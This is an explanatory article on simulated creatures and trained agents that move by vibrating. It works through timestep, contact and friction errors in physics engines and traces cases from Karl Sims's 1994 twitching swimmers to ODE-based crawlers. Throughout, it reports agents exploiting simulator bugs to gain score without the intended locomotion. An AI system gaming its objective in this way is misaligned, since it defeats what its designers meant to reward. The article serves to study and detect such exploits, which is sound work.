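# Documented cases of evolved and learned agents vibrating to move in physics simulators

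## How a physics simulator handles time, contact and friction

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated soft robots that in 2013 evolved to move across the floor by vibrating. This worked because the simulator let the robots sink into the ground and then pushed them out with energy their muscles had not supplied. The case is typical of others, going back to the early 1990s, in which an evolved creature or a trained agent travels by twitching, shaking or jittering. Travel of this kind is a vibration gait. Some vibration gaits are also simulator exploits, meaning that they score well only because the simulator departs from the physics its makers meant it to model. Identifying the exploits takes some knowledge of how simulators work.

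### The loop and the search

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every body and updates them in short steps of simulated time, called timesteps. The *Numerical Methods Primer* in the documentation for DART, an open-source robot simulator, lists what happens in each timestep. First, the controller sets its motor commands. The simulator then calculates the accelerations that the forces produce, updates the velocities, and corrects them so that bodies do not pass through one another. Finally, it moves each body at its new velocity, advances the clock, and starts the next timestep.

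The controller usually updates less often than the physics. It reads the sensors, issues a command, and holds that command for one control step, which may last several timesteps. A controller that issues 50 commands a second has a control step of 20 ms, or four timesteps of 5 ms.

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both run their trials in this loop. An evolutionary algorithm gives each design in a population a fitness score, such as distance travelled, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the high scorers. Reinforcement learning more often adjusts a single policy, the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In both cases, only the score or reward guides the search, not the researcher's intention. A design can increase its distance travelled by walking or by exploiting an error in the simulator's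 arithmetic. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to stories of a genie who grants wishes too literally, and observe that evolution sometimes amplifies minor flaws in simulated physics.

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) write in *Contact Models in Robotics*, a survey of simulation methods, that training a control policy takes billions of calls to the simulator. With that many calls, researchers have good reason to choose a long timestep, since halving it roughly doubles the computation. A search that tries so many movements is also likely to find the few for which the long timestep gives a wrong result.

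### Euler integration and penalty contact

The simplest rule for making the jump is Euler integration. Write h for the timestep, x for position, v for velocity and a for the acceleration at the start of the timestep. Explicit Euler computes

x(new) = x + h·v
v(new) = v + h·a

Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and then moves the body at the new velocity:

v(new) = v + h·a
x(new) = x + h·v(new)

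For a mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by 1 + h²k/m in every timestep of length h, so the oscillation always grows. Under the semi-implicit rule, the energy fluctuates around the right value and stays bounded as long as h is below 2/ω, where ω = √(k/m) is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second. The *Computation* chapter of the documentation for MuJoCo, a simulator popular in reinforcement learning, gives the same limit for the highest natural frequency in a model. It also calls the semi-implicit rule strictly better than the explicit one, which MuJoCo does not offer. The limit still applies to current software such as Newton, another physics engine, whose documentation warns that the timestep for its semi-implicit solver must be small enough for the stiffness and damping in the scene.

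Stiffness becomes a problem mainly at the floor. Penalty contact treats the floor as a spring that acts only while a body overlaps it. If d is the penetration, the depth to which the body has sunk when the simulator checks, then

F = k·d when d > 0, and F = 0 otherwise.

Most versions add damping. A stiff floor keeps the penetration small but raises ω, which requires a short timestep. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2014) describes a simulator that builds soft bodies out of small cubes, or voxels. Hiller and Lipson gave the floor under each voxel the same stiffness as the voxel so that the floor would never require a shorter timestep, and they accepted significant penetration in some cases.

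### A bounce, worked through

A 1 g body hits a floor of stiffness 100 N/m at 0.5 m/s, with no gravity or damping. In exact mechanics, it sinks 1.6 mm and leaves after 9.9 ms at 0.5 m/s, so its energy is unchanged. In a simulation using semi-implicit Euler with a 5 ms timestep, each millimetre of penetration at the start of a timestep changes the velocity by h·k·d/m = 0.5 m/s. The result therefore depends on where the body is when a timestep begins. The table shows the bounce for a body exactly at the surface at time zero and for one 1.25 mm above it (heights in mm, velocities in m/s, upward positive).

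| Time | Height, from the surface | Velocity | Height, from 1.25 mm above | Velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | 0 | −0.50 | +1.25 | −0.50 |
| 5 ms | −2.50 | −0.50 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| 10 ms | +1.25 | +0.75 | −0.63 | +0.13 |
| 15 ms | +5.00 | +0.75 | +1.56 | +0.44 |

The body that starts at the surface has no penetration at time zero, so the simulator applies no force and the body descends at full speed for the whole timestep. It ends up 2.5 mm deep, deeper than a real body could get at that speed. The spring then pushes with 0.25 N for 5 ms, which changes the body's velocity from −0.5 m/s to +0.75 m/s and leaves it with 2.25 times its original energy. The surplus comes from the unopposed descent, because a spring compressed by 2.5 mm holds 0.31 mJ, while the body arrived with 0.125 mJ and lost none of it on the way down. This surplus is free energy in the sense used here, mechanical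 energy that no motor or fall supplied.

The body that starts 1.25 mm up gets two gentler pushes and leaves at about 0.44 m/s, losing 23% of its energy. Starting heights between 0 and 2.5 mm cover every timing of the bounce relative to the simulator's time steps. Bodies that start below 0.5 mm or above 1.5 mm gain energy, and those that start in between lose it. The exit speed ranges from 0.33 to 0.75 m/s, and a body that arrived at random heights would gain 23% in energy per bounce on average.

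A 5 ms timestep is within this body's stability limit, 2/ω = 6.3 ms, but it still simulates a single bounce very inaccurately. Hiller and Lipson use a much stricter rule for the timestep h, h < 1/(2πω), which here gives 0.5 ms. With that timestep, the body that starts at the surface leaves at 0.501 m/s, with 0.3% too much energy, and no alignment changes the energy by as much as 1%.

Unlike a passive body, an agent with muscles or motors can change its phase, the point in its motion at which a timestep begins, by pushing off slightly earlier or holding a leg slightly higher. It can therefore collect the gains and avoid the losses, without having to calculate any of this. A control step is a whole number of timesteps and the simulator repeats the same arithmetic each time, so an agent that once hits the floor at a phase that produces a gain can keep doing so every cycle, and selection or reward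 will favour that rhythm.

Published simulations behave in the same way. In *Stable User-Specific Haptic Rendering of the Virtual Wall*, Gillespie and Cutkosky studied devices that let a person feel a simulated wall through a motorised handle. As a test case, they simulated an undamped ball on a floor with a stiffness of 5000 N/m, updating the floor force every 10 ms, and the ball bounced higher and higher. They explain that the force is always calculated from a slightly old position. As the ball sinks into the floor, the old position is too shallow, so the force is too low. As the ball rises, the old position is too deep, so the force is too high. The floor force also starts late, when the simulated spring is already compressed. They add that with damping, the ball would settle into a steady cycle, a sustained vibration in which the energy introduced balances the energy lost.

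Hanley and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Analytical study of the accuracy of discrete element simulations*, derived the energy error in one timestep of a simulated collision between two equal spheres, for an integration rule more accurate than Euler's. If the spheres are just touching when the timestep begins, the simulation creates k²v²h⁴/4m of energy, where v is the speed of approach and h is the timestep. Halving the timestep therefore cuts this error sixteenfold. *Stability of Extrinsic Cohesive-Zone Model with Penalty-Based Contact* (2025), a study of simulated fracture, found that the alignment of contact crossings with the timestep controls the net balance of energy injected and dissipated.

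### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver does away with the floor spring. At each timestep it detects which bodies touch, then computes the impulses (force multiplied by time) that will stop them from overlapping or their joints from separating. For a contact, write λ for the impulse that pushes the bodies apart and c for the speed at which they separate afterwards. The solver looks for values that satisfy

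λ ≥ 0, c ≥ 0, and λ·c = 0.

In a constraint-type method, the floor can push but never pull, the bodies may not move further into each other, and a contact that is opening carries no force. In the worked example, a solver set to produce no bounce would stop the body at the floor, whatever its phase. *The semi-explicit nonsmooth Newmark time integrator for robust unilateral contact* (2026) compared a constraint-type method with penalty contact in fracture simulations and measured an energy error nearly seven orders of magnitude smaller than that of the stiffest penalty contact it tested.

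Constraint solvers still produce energy errors, though. Le Lidec and colleagues point out that a simulator with fixed timesteps cannot avoid some penetration, because bodies overlap before it detects the contact. The usual remedy adds a separating velocity proportional to the depth of the overlap. To remove 1 mm of overlap within one 5 ms timestep, the solver has to push the body out at 0.2 m/s, and the body keeps that speed unless something removes it. The timing of impulses can also cause energy errors on its own. In *Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics* (2010), a simulated spring bounced on a plane that returned an instantaneous impulse at each touch, and its total energy followed a random walk when it should have stayed constant.

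The two kinds of contact are not sharply separated, and the literature disagrees about how to classify MuJoCo. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) calls MuJoCo's method a smooth penalty formulation, in contrast to the Bullet engine's iterative constraint solver. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) and Le Lidec and colleagues class it as a relaxed version of the constraint problem. The second reading fits MuJoCo's own account better: it solves for all contact forces together, taking the motor forces into account, but deliberately keeps contacts soft. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this softness makes a resting contact sink in proportion to the load it carries. In one test that drops a simulated Atlas humanoid, bodies in MuJoCo overlapped by tens of millimetres.

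Overly stiff contacts are still a concern for simulator developers. MuJoCo introduced a new integrator in September 2026. According to its documentation, a contact too stiff for the timestep would rebound on impact, so by default the integrator replaces it with the stiffest contact that won't rebound.

### Friction, and sliding by varying load

Free energy on its own only makes a body bounce. To get anywhere, the body has to push against the ground harder in one direction than in the other, and that depends on friction. Nearly all simulators use some form of Coulomb friction:

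|F(sideways)| ≤ μ·N

The friction force can't exceed μN, where N is the load, the force pressing the surfaces together, and μ is a fixed number for the pair of materials. The contact sticks while friction is below this limit and slides when friction reaches it, with friction opposing the sliding.

Because the friction limit rises and falls with the load, a body can travel without lifting a foot. Suppose a robot weighs 10 N, stands on a front and a rear foot, and has μ = 0.5. It leans back, so the rear foot carries 8 N and the front foot 2 N. The rear foot can resist 4 N of sideways force and the front foot only 1 N. If the robot pushes its feet apart with 2 N, the front foot slides forward and the rear foot stays put. It then leans forward and pulls its feet together with 2 N. The rear foot slides forward this time, so both feet end up ahead of where they started.

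A single shaking foot can do the same much faster. The foot carries less than the body's weight while the body accelerates downwards, and more while the body accelerates upwards. If the foot moves forward when the load is light and pushes back when it is heavy, the body creeps forward with every shake. None of this requires an error in the simulator.

Errors arise when the simulator checks load and grip only once per timestep. In Hiller and Lipson's simulator, a voxel on the floor stays put until the sideways force exceeds the friction limit for its load at that moment. They note that a voxel "can be unweighted and then moved laterally", which is the light phase just described. But a voxel that carries no load when the simulator checks can move sideways without resistance for the entire timestep, even if a real one would have landed halfway through.

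The simulator can also get the amount of grip wrong. Over a whole bounce, the largest sideways impulse that friction can deliver is μ times the total impulse from the floor. For the 1 g body, the true floor impulse is 1.0 mN·s. With the 5 ms timestep, it is 1.25 mN·s for the body that starts at the surface, all in a single timestep, and 0.94 mN·s for the one that starts 1.25 mm higher. Phase therefore determines how much grip the agent gets as well as how much energy. An agent that pushes backwards in the overloaded timesteps and swings forward in the unloaded ones benefits from both errors.

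### How fast a controller can shake

One full oscillation takes at least two commands, one in each direction. A controller can therefore command oscillation at no more than half its control rate, or 25 Hz if it issues 50 commands a second. With a 5 ms timestep, each 25 Hz cycle lasts eight timesteps, so every shake can meet the floor at the same point in the cycle. If a search produces a controller that reverses its motors at the highest available rate, the recording will show oscillation at half the control rate, so this frequency is useful to look for.

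The limit applies to commands, not to the body. Gillespie and Cutkosky report that simulated walls typically chatter at 10 to 50 Hz, and that people usually cause this by touching the wall once with the finger held at a certain stiffness, not by moving the finger back and forth. A simulated leg that presses steadily on a badly computed floor may likewise vibrate faster than its commands can change.

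### Three things that look alike

It can be hard to tell from video whether an agent is exploiting the simulator, using a vibration gait that real physics allows, or jittering in a way that doesn't help it move. The difference matters because an exploit requires a repair to the simulator, while a gait that real physics allows may be a legitimate solution, however odd it looks. Engineers have built robots that travel by vibration. Idle jitter doesn't lower the agent's score, so the search doesn't remove it, but it can wear out real motors.

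The most direct check for an exploit is to rerun the same controller with a much shorter timestep and the same control rate. If the agent stops travelling, its movement probably depended on the long timestep. Checking the energy balance also helps, since Hanley and O'Sullivan note that a timestep that is too long often shows up as energy with no source.

A gait that still works at the shorter timestep may depend on other simulator errors, some of which have little to do with time. Le Lidec and colleagues describe engines that simplify the problem by replacing the round limit on sideways friction with a four-sided one, which biases the friction force towards the corners at any timestep. Other engines let a sliding contact carry force across a small gap, equal to the timestep h times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed, so this error shrinks with the timestep. A foot sliding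 at 0.2 m/s with μ = 0.5 and h = 5 ms would hover half a millimetre above the floor. Running the gait in a second engine with a different contact model catches some of these errors. A physical robot is a better test, but a gait can fail there for reasons other than the vibration, because other differences between simulation and hardware also contribute to the loss of performance known as the reality gap.

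Idle jitter requires a different check, in which researchers smooth the motor commands and remeasure how far the agent travels. If it goes just as far as before, the shaking did not move it.

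## Twitching swimmers in Karl Sims's experiments, 1994

The best-known early case took place in water, where there was no floor for a body to sink into. In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, wrote a program that evolved simulated animals made of rectangular blocks. His four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows some that swim, walk, jump or follow a light, and others that fight over a green cube.

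Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for bodies that people had designed. Sims evolved the body and the controller together, which let them adapt to each other, as he points out in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), a companion paper on creatures that compete with each other.

### Bodies, muscles and scores

A creature's genes form a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node specifies a block's size, the joint that attaches it to its parent block, and a small neural circuit. The program grows the body by following the arrows, so a node with an arrow back to itself produces a chain of similar segments. The neurons perform simple operations on their inputs. Two of the available types are oscillators, whose output rises and falls even when the input stays constant, so rhythmic signals evolve easily.

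The circuits drive the joints, and Sims limited the strength of each joint's muscle in proportion to the largest cross-section of the two blocks it connected. If this means the larger block sets the limit, a small block on a large body gets a muscle sized for the large body, which can shake the small block very fast.

A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations. The best fifth survived each generation, and their altered offspring replaced the rest. Each trial lasted about ten simulated seconds. The swimming score was the speed of the creature's centre of mass, based on its greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles scored low. Sims also gave extra weight to speed in the last part of the trial, to reward continued swimming over one big push at the start. That weighting also favours any creature that keeps accelerating, which may well include one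 that gains energy from numerical errors.

### What the creatures did

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method to calculate motion, which worked well for ordinary movement but could accumulate errors when movement was faster. Some swimmers evolved to exploit these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, gaining free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

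The jumpers exploited a different bug, in the code that detects and responds to collisions. If a creature knocked corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers.

Both behaviours are simulator exploits, but only the swimmers' twitching is a vibration gait. Lehman and colleagues also describe a third trick that is neither a simulator exploit nor a vibration gait. In the first attempts to evolve walking, creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, sometimes somersaulting to travel further. A tall, rigid body would fall in the real world too, so the fault was in the scoring. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle to a stable height before the trial began.

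The swimmers' environment had no gravity and no ground, so their exploit can't have depended on ground contact. The soft robots of 2013, by contrast, got their energy from sinking into the floor. Lehman and colleagues attribute the swimmers' exploit to the Euler integration.

### Why fast motion gains energy

As noted earlier, explicit Euler multiplies the energy of an undamped spring by 1 + (ωh)² in every timestep, where ω is the natural frequency and h the timestep. On a plot of a swinging limb's position against its velocity, scaled so that energy is proportional to the squared distance from the centre, the true motion follows a circle. Explicit Euler moves along a tangent for the whole timestep, so the point always lands outside the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the tangent step has length ωh, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the centre, and therefore the energy, grows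 by a factor of 1 + (ωh)².

At a timestep of 1/30 s, the energy grows as follows:

| Frequency of the motion | Timesteps per cycle | Energy gained per timestep | Energy after one second, as a multiple of the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 Hz | 60 | 1.1% | 1.4 |
| 1 Hz | 30 | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| 2 Hz | 15 | 18% | 128 |
| 5 Hz | 6 | 110% | over 4 billion |

Drag would probably hide the error in a slow paddling stroke, but a 5 Hz twitch more than doubles its energy 30 times a second. Drag and the joint limits would keep any creature from reaching four billion times its starting energy, but the table shows why a method that "worked well for typical motion" could fail so badly for a twitch. The gain per timestep rises with the square of the frequency, so selection would have strongly favored faster movements.

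These figures illustrate the error and do not reconstruct Sims's code. Lehman and colleagues don't give his timestep or say which Euler rule he used. "Simple Euler" usually means the explicit rule. The semi-implicit rule would keep the energy of the 5 Hz motion bounded, and at this timestep the energy would grow without limit only for springs faster than about 9.5 Hz.

The creatures had springs, at least in the version that Sims published. When a joint turned past its limit, a spring force pushed it back, so a limb that repeatedly hit its limit would have bounced much like a body on a penalty-contact floor. A muscle could also act as a spring, because Sims allowed it to take its signal directly from the joint's angle sensor. With a negative weight on that signal, the muscle would pull the joint back harder the further it turned. A light block on a strong muscle of this kind would have a high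 natural frequency, which fits the report that the twitching parts were small.

Extra energy in a limb still has to be converted into forward motion. In Sims's water model, each exposed face of a block meets a resistance proportional to its area and to the component of its velocity perpendicular to the face, so a panel pushes hard against the water when it moves flat-on and slips through when it moves edge-on. If a paddle on a stationary body sweeps back at 2 m/s for 0.1 s and returns at 0.5 m/s for 0.4 s, always flat-on, the two pushes cancel exactly, so the faster backstroke gives no net thrust. The creature has to present its faces differently on the two strokes. Once it does, a limb that swings harder gives more thrust.

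### Drag that overshoots

The water model is a second possible source of energy. Real drag can only slow a body relative to the water. If a simulator calculates drag once and applies it for a whole timestep, the drag can stop the body and then push it backward.

Suppose a flat panel of density ρ and thickness t moves flat-on at velocity v, and the drag on each square metre is c·v. Its velocity after one timestep is

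v(new) = v·(1 − r), where r = h·c/(ρ·t).

The panel's area cancels out because drag and mass both increase in proportion to it. If r is below 1, the panel slows down as it should. If r is between 1 and 2, the panel reverses direction at every timestep but still loses speed. If r is above 2, it speeds up with each reversal. The table gives the velocity of three panels as dense as water, with a timestep of 1/30 s and an invented drag of 900 N per square metre at 1 m/s.

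| Thickness | r | At the start | After 1 timestep | After 2 | After 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 cm | 0.5 | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.125 m/s |
| 2 cm | 1.5 | 1 m/s | −0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | −0.125 m/s |
| 1 cm | 3 | 1 m/s | −2 m/s | 4 m/s | −8 m/s |

The thinnest panel shakes more and more violently, although no muscle drives it. This happens with both Euler rules because in both, drag depends on the velocity at the start of the timestep.

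This overshoot may partly explain Sims's swimmers, because thin parts overshoot first and the creatures twitched small parts. It fits less well with the account by Lehman and colleagues, who connect the errors with fast motion. Since r does not depend on speed, a thin panel would overshoot even when it moved slowly. The spring error looks like the better explanation, though the two could have occurred together.

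*Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, by the biologist Thomas Ray, describes a later system derived from Sims's, in which drag also depended on area and velocity. Ray's creatures sometimes gained unnatural amounts of momentum. He attributes some of the excess speed to a separate mistake. Blocks could overlap, and the program counted the drag on faces hidden inside other blocks, so several blocks in the same place produced a very strong force. Ray mostly chose creatures for their looks, so such errors can appear without a search for speed.

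### The simulator as published

By the time Sims described his simulator at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in July 1994, he had replaced Euler integration with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method. A Runge-Kutta method calculates the forces at several trial points within a timestep and combines them so that most of the error cancels. Fehlberg's version makes one more evaluation to estimate the remaining error, and shortens the timestep if that error is too large. Sims's simulator typically took one to five timesteps per 1/30 s video frame, so each timestep lasted about 7 to 33 ms.

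For the 5 Hz motion at a timestep of 1/30 s, the standard fourth-order Fehlberg formula adds 0.5% to the energy per timestep, while explicit Euler adds 110%. At five timesteps per frame, the Fehlberg formula adds less than one part in a million. A creature could still twitch under this method, but it would gain almost no energy from numerical error by doing so.

Sims updated the neurons twice in every timestep so that signals could cross several neurons with less delay. Usually, one control step covers several timesteps. In Sims's simulations, a muscle could receive a new command at every timestep and reverse direction each time, which allows a 15 Hz shake at the longest timestep.

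A better integrator helps little with collisions, because it relies on forces that change smoothly and contact forces start suddenly. Sims therefore handled collisions separately. When two parts met, or a part met the ground, the simulator went back and shortened the timestep if necessary to keep any new penetration below a set tolerance. It then applied an instantaneous impulse if the parts were moving fast, or a penalty spring if they were moving slowly. Parts joined to each other could overlap near the joint but not swing through each other. Before each trial, the program discarded creatures whose parts stayed stuck inside one another.

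Ray reports Sims as saying that the physics was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. Euler integration requires about the least computation of any available method, which may be why Sims started with it.

Lehman and colleagues say that Sims patched the exploits and that the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, but they don't describe the patches. The switch from Euler to Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integration very probably stopped the twitching swimmers. It is harder to guess which of the collision rules, if any, Sims added because of the jumpers.

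The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, quotes a warning from Sims's description of his simulator. Sims wrote, presumably from experience, that any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one.

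### How good the record is

Sims's conference paper contains the warning but describes no twitching swimmers or creatures that strike themselves. Its swimmers paddle, wag their tails, scull with special limbs or wind through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures shuffle, hobble or hop, and some rock themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. This rocking gait isn't necessarily a cheat, since shifting the load can move a body forward under real friction too.

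Sims's web page for the video links to another that includes "Virtual Creature Bloopers", described there as outtakes with unexpected methods of cheating. This is good evidence that Sims saw creatures exploit his system and kept the footage, but the description doesn't identify the methods, and falling over would count as one.

The story of the self-striking creatures was circulating within a few years. In a mailing list post, *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, Witham (1997) recalls a physics bug that let creatures gain momentum by "clacking two parts together", and says Sims found the bug this way. Hayles tells a more colourful version, in which creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. Hayles attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world handled conservation of momentum.

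A bug of that kind could certainly move a creature. When one part of a creature hits another, the two parts should receive equal and opposite impulses, so the creature as a whole should gain no momentum. If the code applied only one of those impulses, the creature could push itself along by hitting itself. For example, if a 0.5 kg paddle struck a 4.5 kg body at 2 m/s and did not bounce, the missing impulse would be 0.9 N·s. The whole creature would gain 0.18 m/s with each blow, and it could keep hitting itself for as long as the trial lasted.

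The paddle story is still doubtful as history. Hayles gives no source for it, and the passage from Sims that follows in the essay is the general warning, which mentions neither paddles nor blows. Hayles had seen Sims's videotape through a colleague, Nicholas Gessler, and credits Gessler with many of the essay's ideas, so the story may have passed through several people. Hayles's and Witham's versions both most resemble the jumpers that knocked their corners together, and neither mentions jumping, a fast twitch or Euler integration. The story is therefore poor evidence for the twitching swimmers, even though both involve creatures that moved by exploiting flaws in the simulated physics.

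Of these accounts, only the one by Lehman and colleagues describes the twitching. Its main advantage over the others is that Sims is a co-author. The organisers asked researchers for first-hand stories and made the contributors of each selected story co-authors, so the account very probably comes from Sims or had his approval. But it dates from 24 years after the experiments, runs to a few sentences, and gives no frequency, speed or timestep. There is little reason to doubt that the swimmers twitched and that Euler integration was the cause, but without Sims's original code nobody can work out how much energy a twitch gained or whether the drag contributed.

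## Rebuilding the experiments on ready-made physics engines, 2001 to 2012

Sims wrote his own physics code and ran it on a parallel supercomputer. By the late 1990s, researchers could buy or download a general-purpose physics engine, often one made for games, and run it on an ordinary PC. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) lists five groups that had recently evolved bodies and controllers together. Three of the five used the same commercial engine, MathEngine.

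### Explosions on MathEngine

Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000, while working for the company that made MathEngine. They kept most of Sims's design but built the creatures from round-ended cylinders and used muscles that drove each joint towards a target angle. They simulated the crawlers on flat ground with gravity and friction, though their paper doesn't specify the friction model. They usually used a timestep of 50 ms, while Sims's timesteps were typically no longer than 33 ms.

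Some creatures moved so violently that the constraint solver could not find a solution within the timestep. The engine then gave their body parts wrong velocities, and the creatures seemed to explode, with parts flying off in random directions. Limiting the joint forces did not prevent this. Taylor and Massey therefore counted the warnings that MathEngine issued when a simulation was close to failing, and aborted a creature's trial if the count exceeded a set number. They also aborted trials when they detected an explosion, for instance from very high speeds. A shorter timestep would have made the simulation more stable, but slower.

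This is instability rather than a vibration gait. Taylor and Massey describe no creature that moved by shaking itself, and they don't say whether exploding helped any creature travel farther. It may well have, because most runs scored the movement of the centre of mass, which wrong velocities can shift. The checks would also have missed a creature that gained a little energy without triggering many warnings.

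The tricks that certainly gained distance exploited the scoring. Some swimmers gave one push and coasted. Others started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried giving more weight to the end of the trial, as Sims had, and in some runs they scored swimmers by the body part that had moved least.

Ray also used MathEngine and treated the instability as a source of interesting behaviour. According to Taylor and Massey, Ray selected some creatures whose parts flew apart and then returned to their places, and rejected those that never recovered. The parts could return because MathEngine used a correction method called Baumgarte stabilisation.

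### How Baumgarte stabilisation can add energy

Baumgarte stabilisation, named after the author of a 1972 paper, is a gradual version of the overlap correction described earlier. The solver gives the bodies a separating velocity of

β × depth ÷ timestep

where β is the share of the overlap to remove in one timestep. The same rule pulls a separated joint back together. With β = 0.2, a depth of 5 mm and a timestep of 1/60 s, the velocity is 0.2 × 0.005 × 60 = 0.06 m/s. The body rises 1 mm in that timestep, which leaves 4 mm, so the next correction is 0.048 m/s.

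This does little harm when a single block lands on the floor. To sink 5 mm in one timestep, the block must be falling at 0.3 m/s or more, so the correction returns at most a fifth of its speed and 4% of its energy. Gravity then pulls it back down by 0.16 m/s in every timestep, so the solver has to keep pushing, more gently each time, until the block settles at the surface.

Stronger corrections leave the block with some upward speed. With β = 0.8 and a depth of 10 mm, the block starts to rise at 0.48 m/s, and two timesteps later it is above the floor and still rising at 0.32 m/s, so it has bounced off a contact that should not bounce. It still has less energy than it had before the contact, because it must have been falling at 0.6 m/s or more to sink that deep.

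A jointed creature can get out more energy than it puts in, because it can sink a light load and raise a heavy one. For example, it might stamp a 50 g foot at 0.3 m/s, which takes about 2 mJ, and leave the foot 5 mm deep in the ground. It then shifts 1 kg of body weight onto that foot. Baumgarte's rule sets a velocity rather than a force, so the solver applies whatever impulse is needed to raise the full 1 kg at 0.06 m/s. Raising it by 5 mm takes 49 mJ, more than 20 times the energy of the stamp, and the solver supplies nine-tenths of this within ten timesteps. The creature can use the extra height to tip or slide forward, then stamp again.

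Solid ground can hold a load up but can't lift it, so this lift adds energy that real ground would not supply. The gain depends on the foot sinking while it is light, between two of the simulator's checks. At a 5 ms timestep, the same foot could sink only 1.5 mm, and the lift would add 15 mJ. None of the papers from this period describes a creature that evolved this trick, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

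Engine developers have added protections against these side effects. The *Open Dynamics Engine v0.5 User Guide* (Smith, 2004) describes an optional cap on the correcting velocity, off by default, that helps stop deeply embedded objects from "popping" out. Another setting lets bodies rest slightly below the surface so that they don't jitter as contacts repeatedly form and break. *Integration parameters*, a documentation page for the current engine Rapier, describes solving each small step with the correction and then again without it, which can keep the correcting velocity from carrying over into later motion.

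### Tuning the Open Dynamics Engine

Smith's Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) was free. Catto (2011), who writes physics engines for games, calls it probably the first open-source 3D engine suited to games. Its error reduction parameter (ERP) corresponds to β. The default is 0.2, and Smith recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8. A second setting, constraint force mixing (CFM), makes a contact or joint give way in proportion to the force on it. Catto at first thought both settings were fudge factors.

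Miconi and Channon used ODE with a 10 ms timestep to evolve crawlers like those of Sims. Their paper, *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution* (2005), lists the settings but mentions no trouble with the physics. In an appendix to the doctoral thesis *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), Miconi describes bodies that gain energy, accelerate without limit or burst at the joints, and warns that evolution exploits such errors. Miconi found stable settings only after long trial and error, and reports no further cases of creatures exploiting unphysical behaviour. This implies that there were earlier cases, but Miconi doesn't describe how those creatures moved or whether the errors helped them travel farther.

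The settings were an ERP of 0.015, far below Smith's recommended range, and a CFM of 0.01, at least a thousand times the default. Miconi calls these values non-obvious and doesn't explain why they work. Smith's formulas may explain why, and the table applies them to a foot 5 mm deep in the ground at a 10 ms timestep, assuming the same values govern both contacts and joints.

| | ODE defaults (single precision) | Miconi's settings |
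| --- | --- | --- |
| ERP | 0.2 | 0.015 |
| CFM | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Speed at which the ground pushes out a very light foot | 0.1 m/s | 0.0075 m/s |
| Greatest load the ground can support at that depth | 10,000 N | 0.75 N |

With the default settings, the ground lifts any creature that puts its weight on a sunken foot. Miconi's settings remove this lift because a 1 kg creature weighs 13 times more than the ground can support at that depth, so the foot sinks further. They also make the ground unrealistically soft.

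Miconi also says that the same engine's inaccuracies forced Chaumont and colleagues to adjust both the simulation and the fitness function extensively. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults* (2006), Chaumont, Egli and Adami mention only one such precaution, limiting each hinge to a single axis for stability. They evolved walkers and then creatures that threw a block as far as possible. One picture of the walkers includes a "wobbler", but the paper doesn't explain how it moved. The paper also gives no timestep or friction model and reports no exploit, so the name alone is not enough to classify the wobbler.

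### Fast joints and shuffling feet

Miconi and Channon evolved something close to a vibration gait. Their "bouncers" oscillated one or more joints very quickly and used the momentum to jump forward, with the moving part completing exactly one cycle per jump. The motors had a top speed of 4 radians per second and a force limit of 4 N, so fast oscillations had to be small. For example, a joint that reversed every tenth of a second could swing through only 23 degrees.

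Jumping by swinging a limb is possible under real physics, and the paper gives no sign that the bouncers gained energy from simulation errors. But it reports no run with a shorter timestep to check this.

Miconi and Channon distinguish this gait from "jittering", which they define as disordered movement that carries the creature slowly along because it happens to be stronger in one direction. They suggest comparing the speed of the limbs with that of the whole creature. If the limbs are much faster, the creature is wasting most of its movement. They say their own creatures don't jitter, but they give no measurements of this ratio. They also left the first eighth of each trial unscored so that a long creature couldn't score well by falling over.

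A simulated robot dog seems to have started out by jittering. In *Observations on the Evolution of Neural Networks*, Wiley used ODE through Breve, a program for artificial-life experiments, to evolve controllers for a four-legged body of fixed shape, scored by the square of the distance it moved forward. Wiley gave the first generation weak joint movements because dogs with stronger random movements would have fallen over. At first the body rocked back and forth on feet that stayed in place. As the rocking grew stronger, the front feet began to "jitter forward slightly". Later they slid far enough to drag the rear feet along, then the rear feet joined in, and finally the dog lifted its feet and walked.

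The jitter gained only a little distance, and selection soon replaced it with walking. Wiley did not treat it as a fault and took no measures against it. The jitter could be the ordinary effect of shifting load under real friction. Wiley noticed that in one of the later bounding gaits, the heavy head pressed down on the front feet, so they slid back less than the rear feet slid forward.

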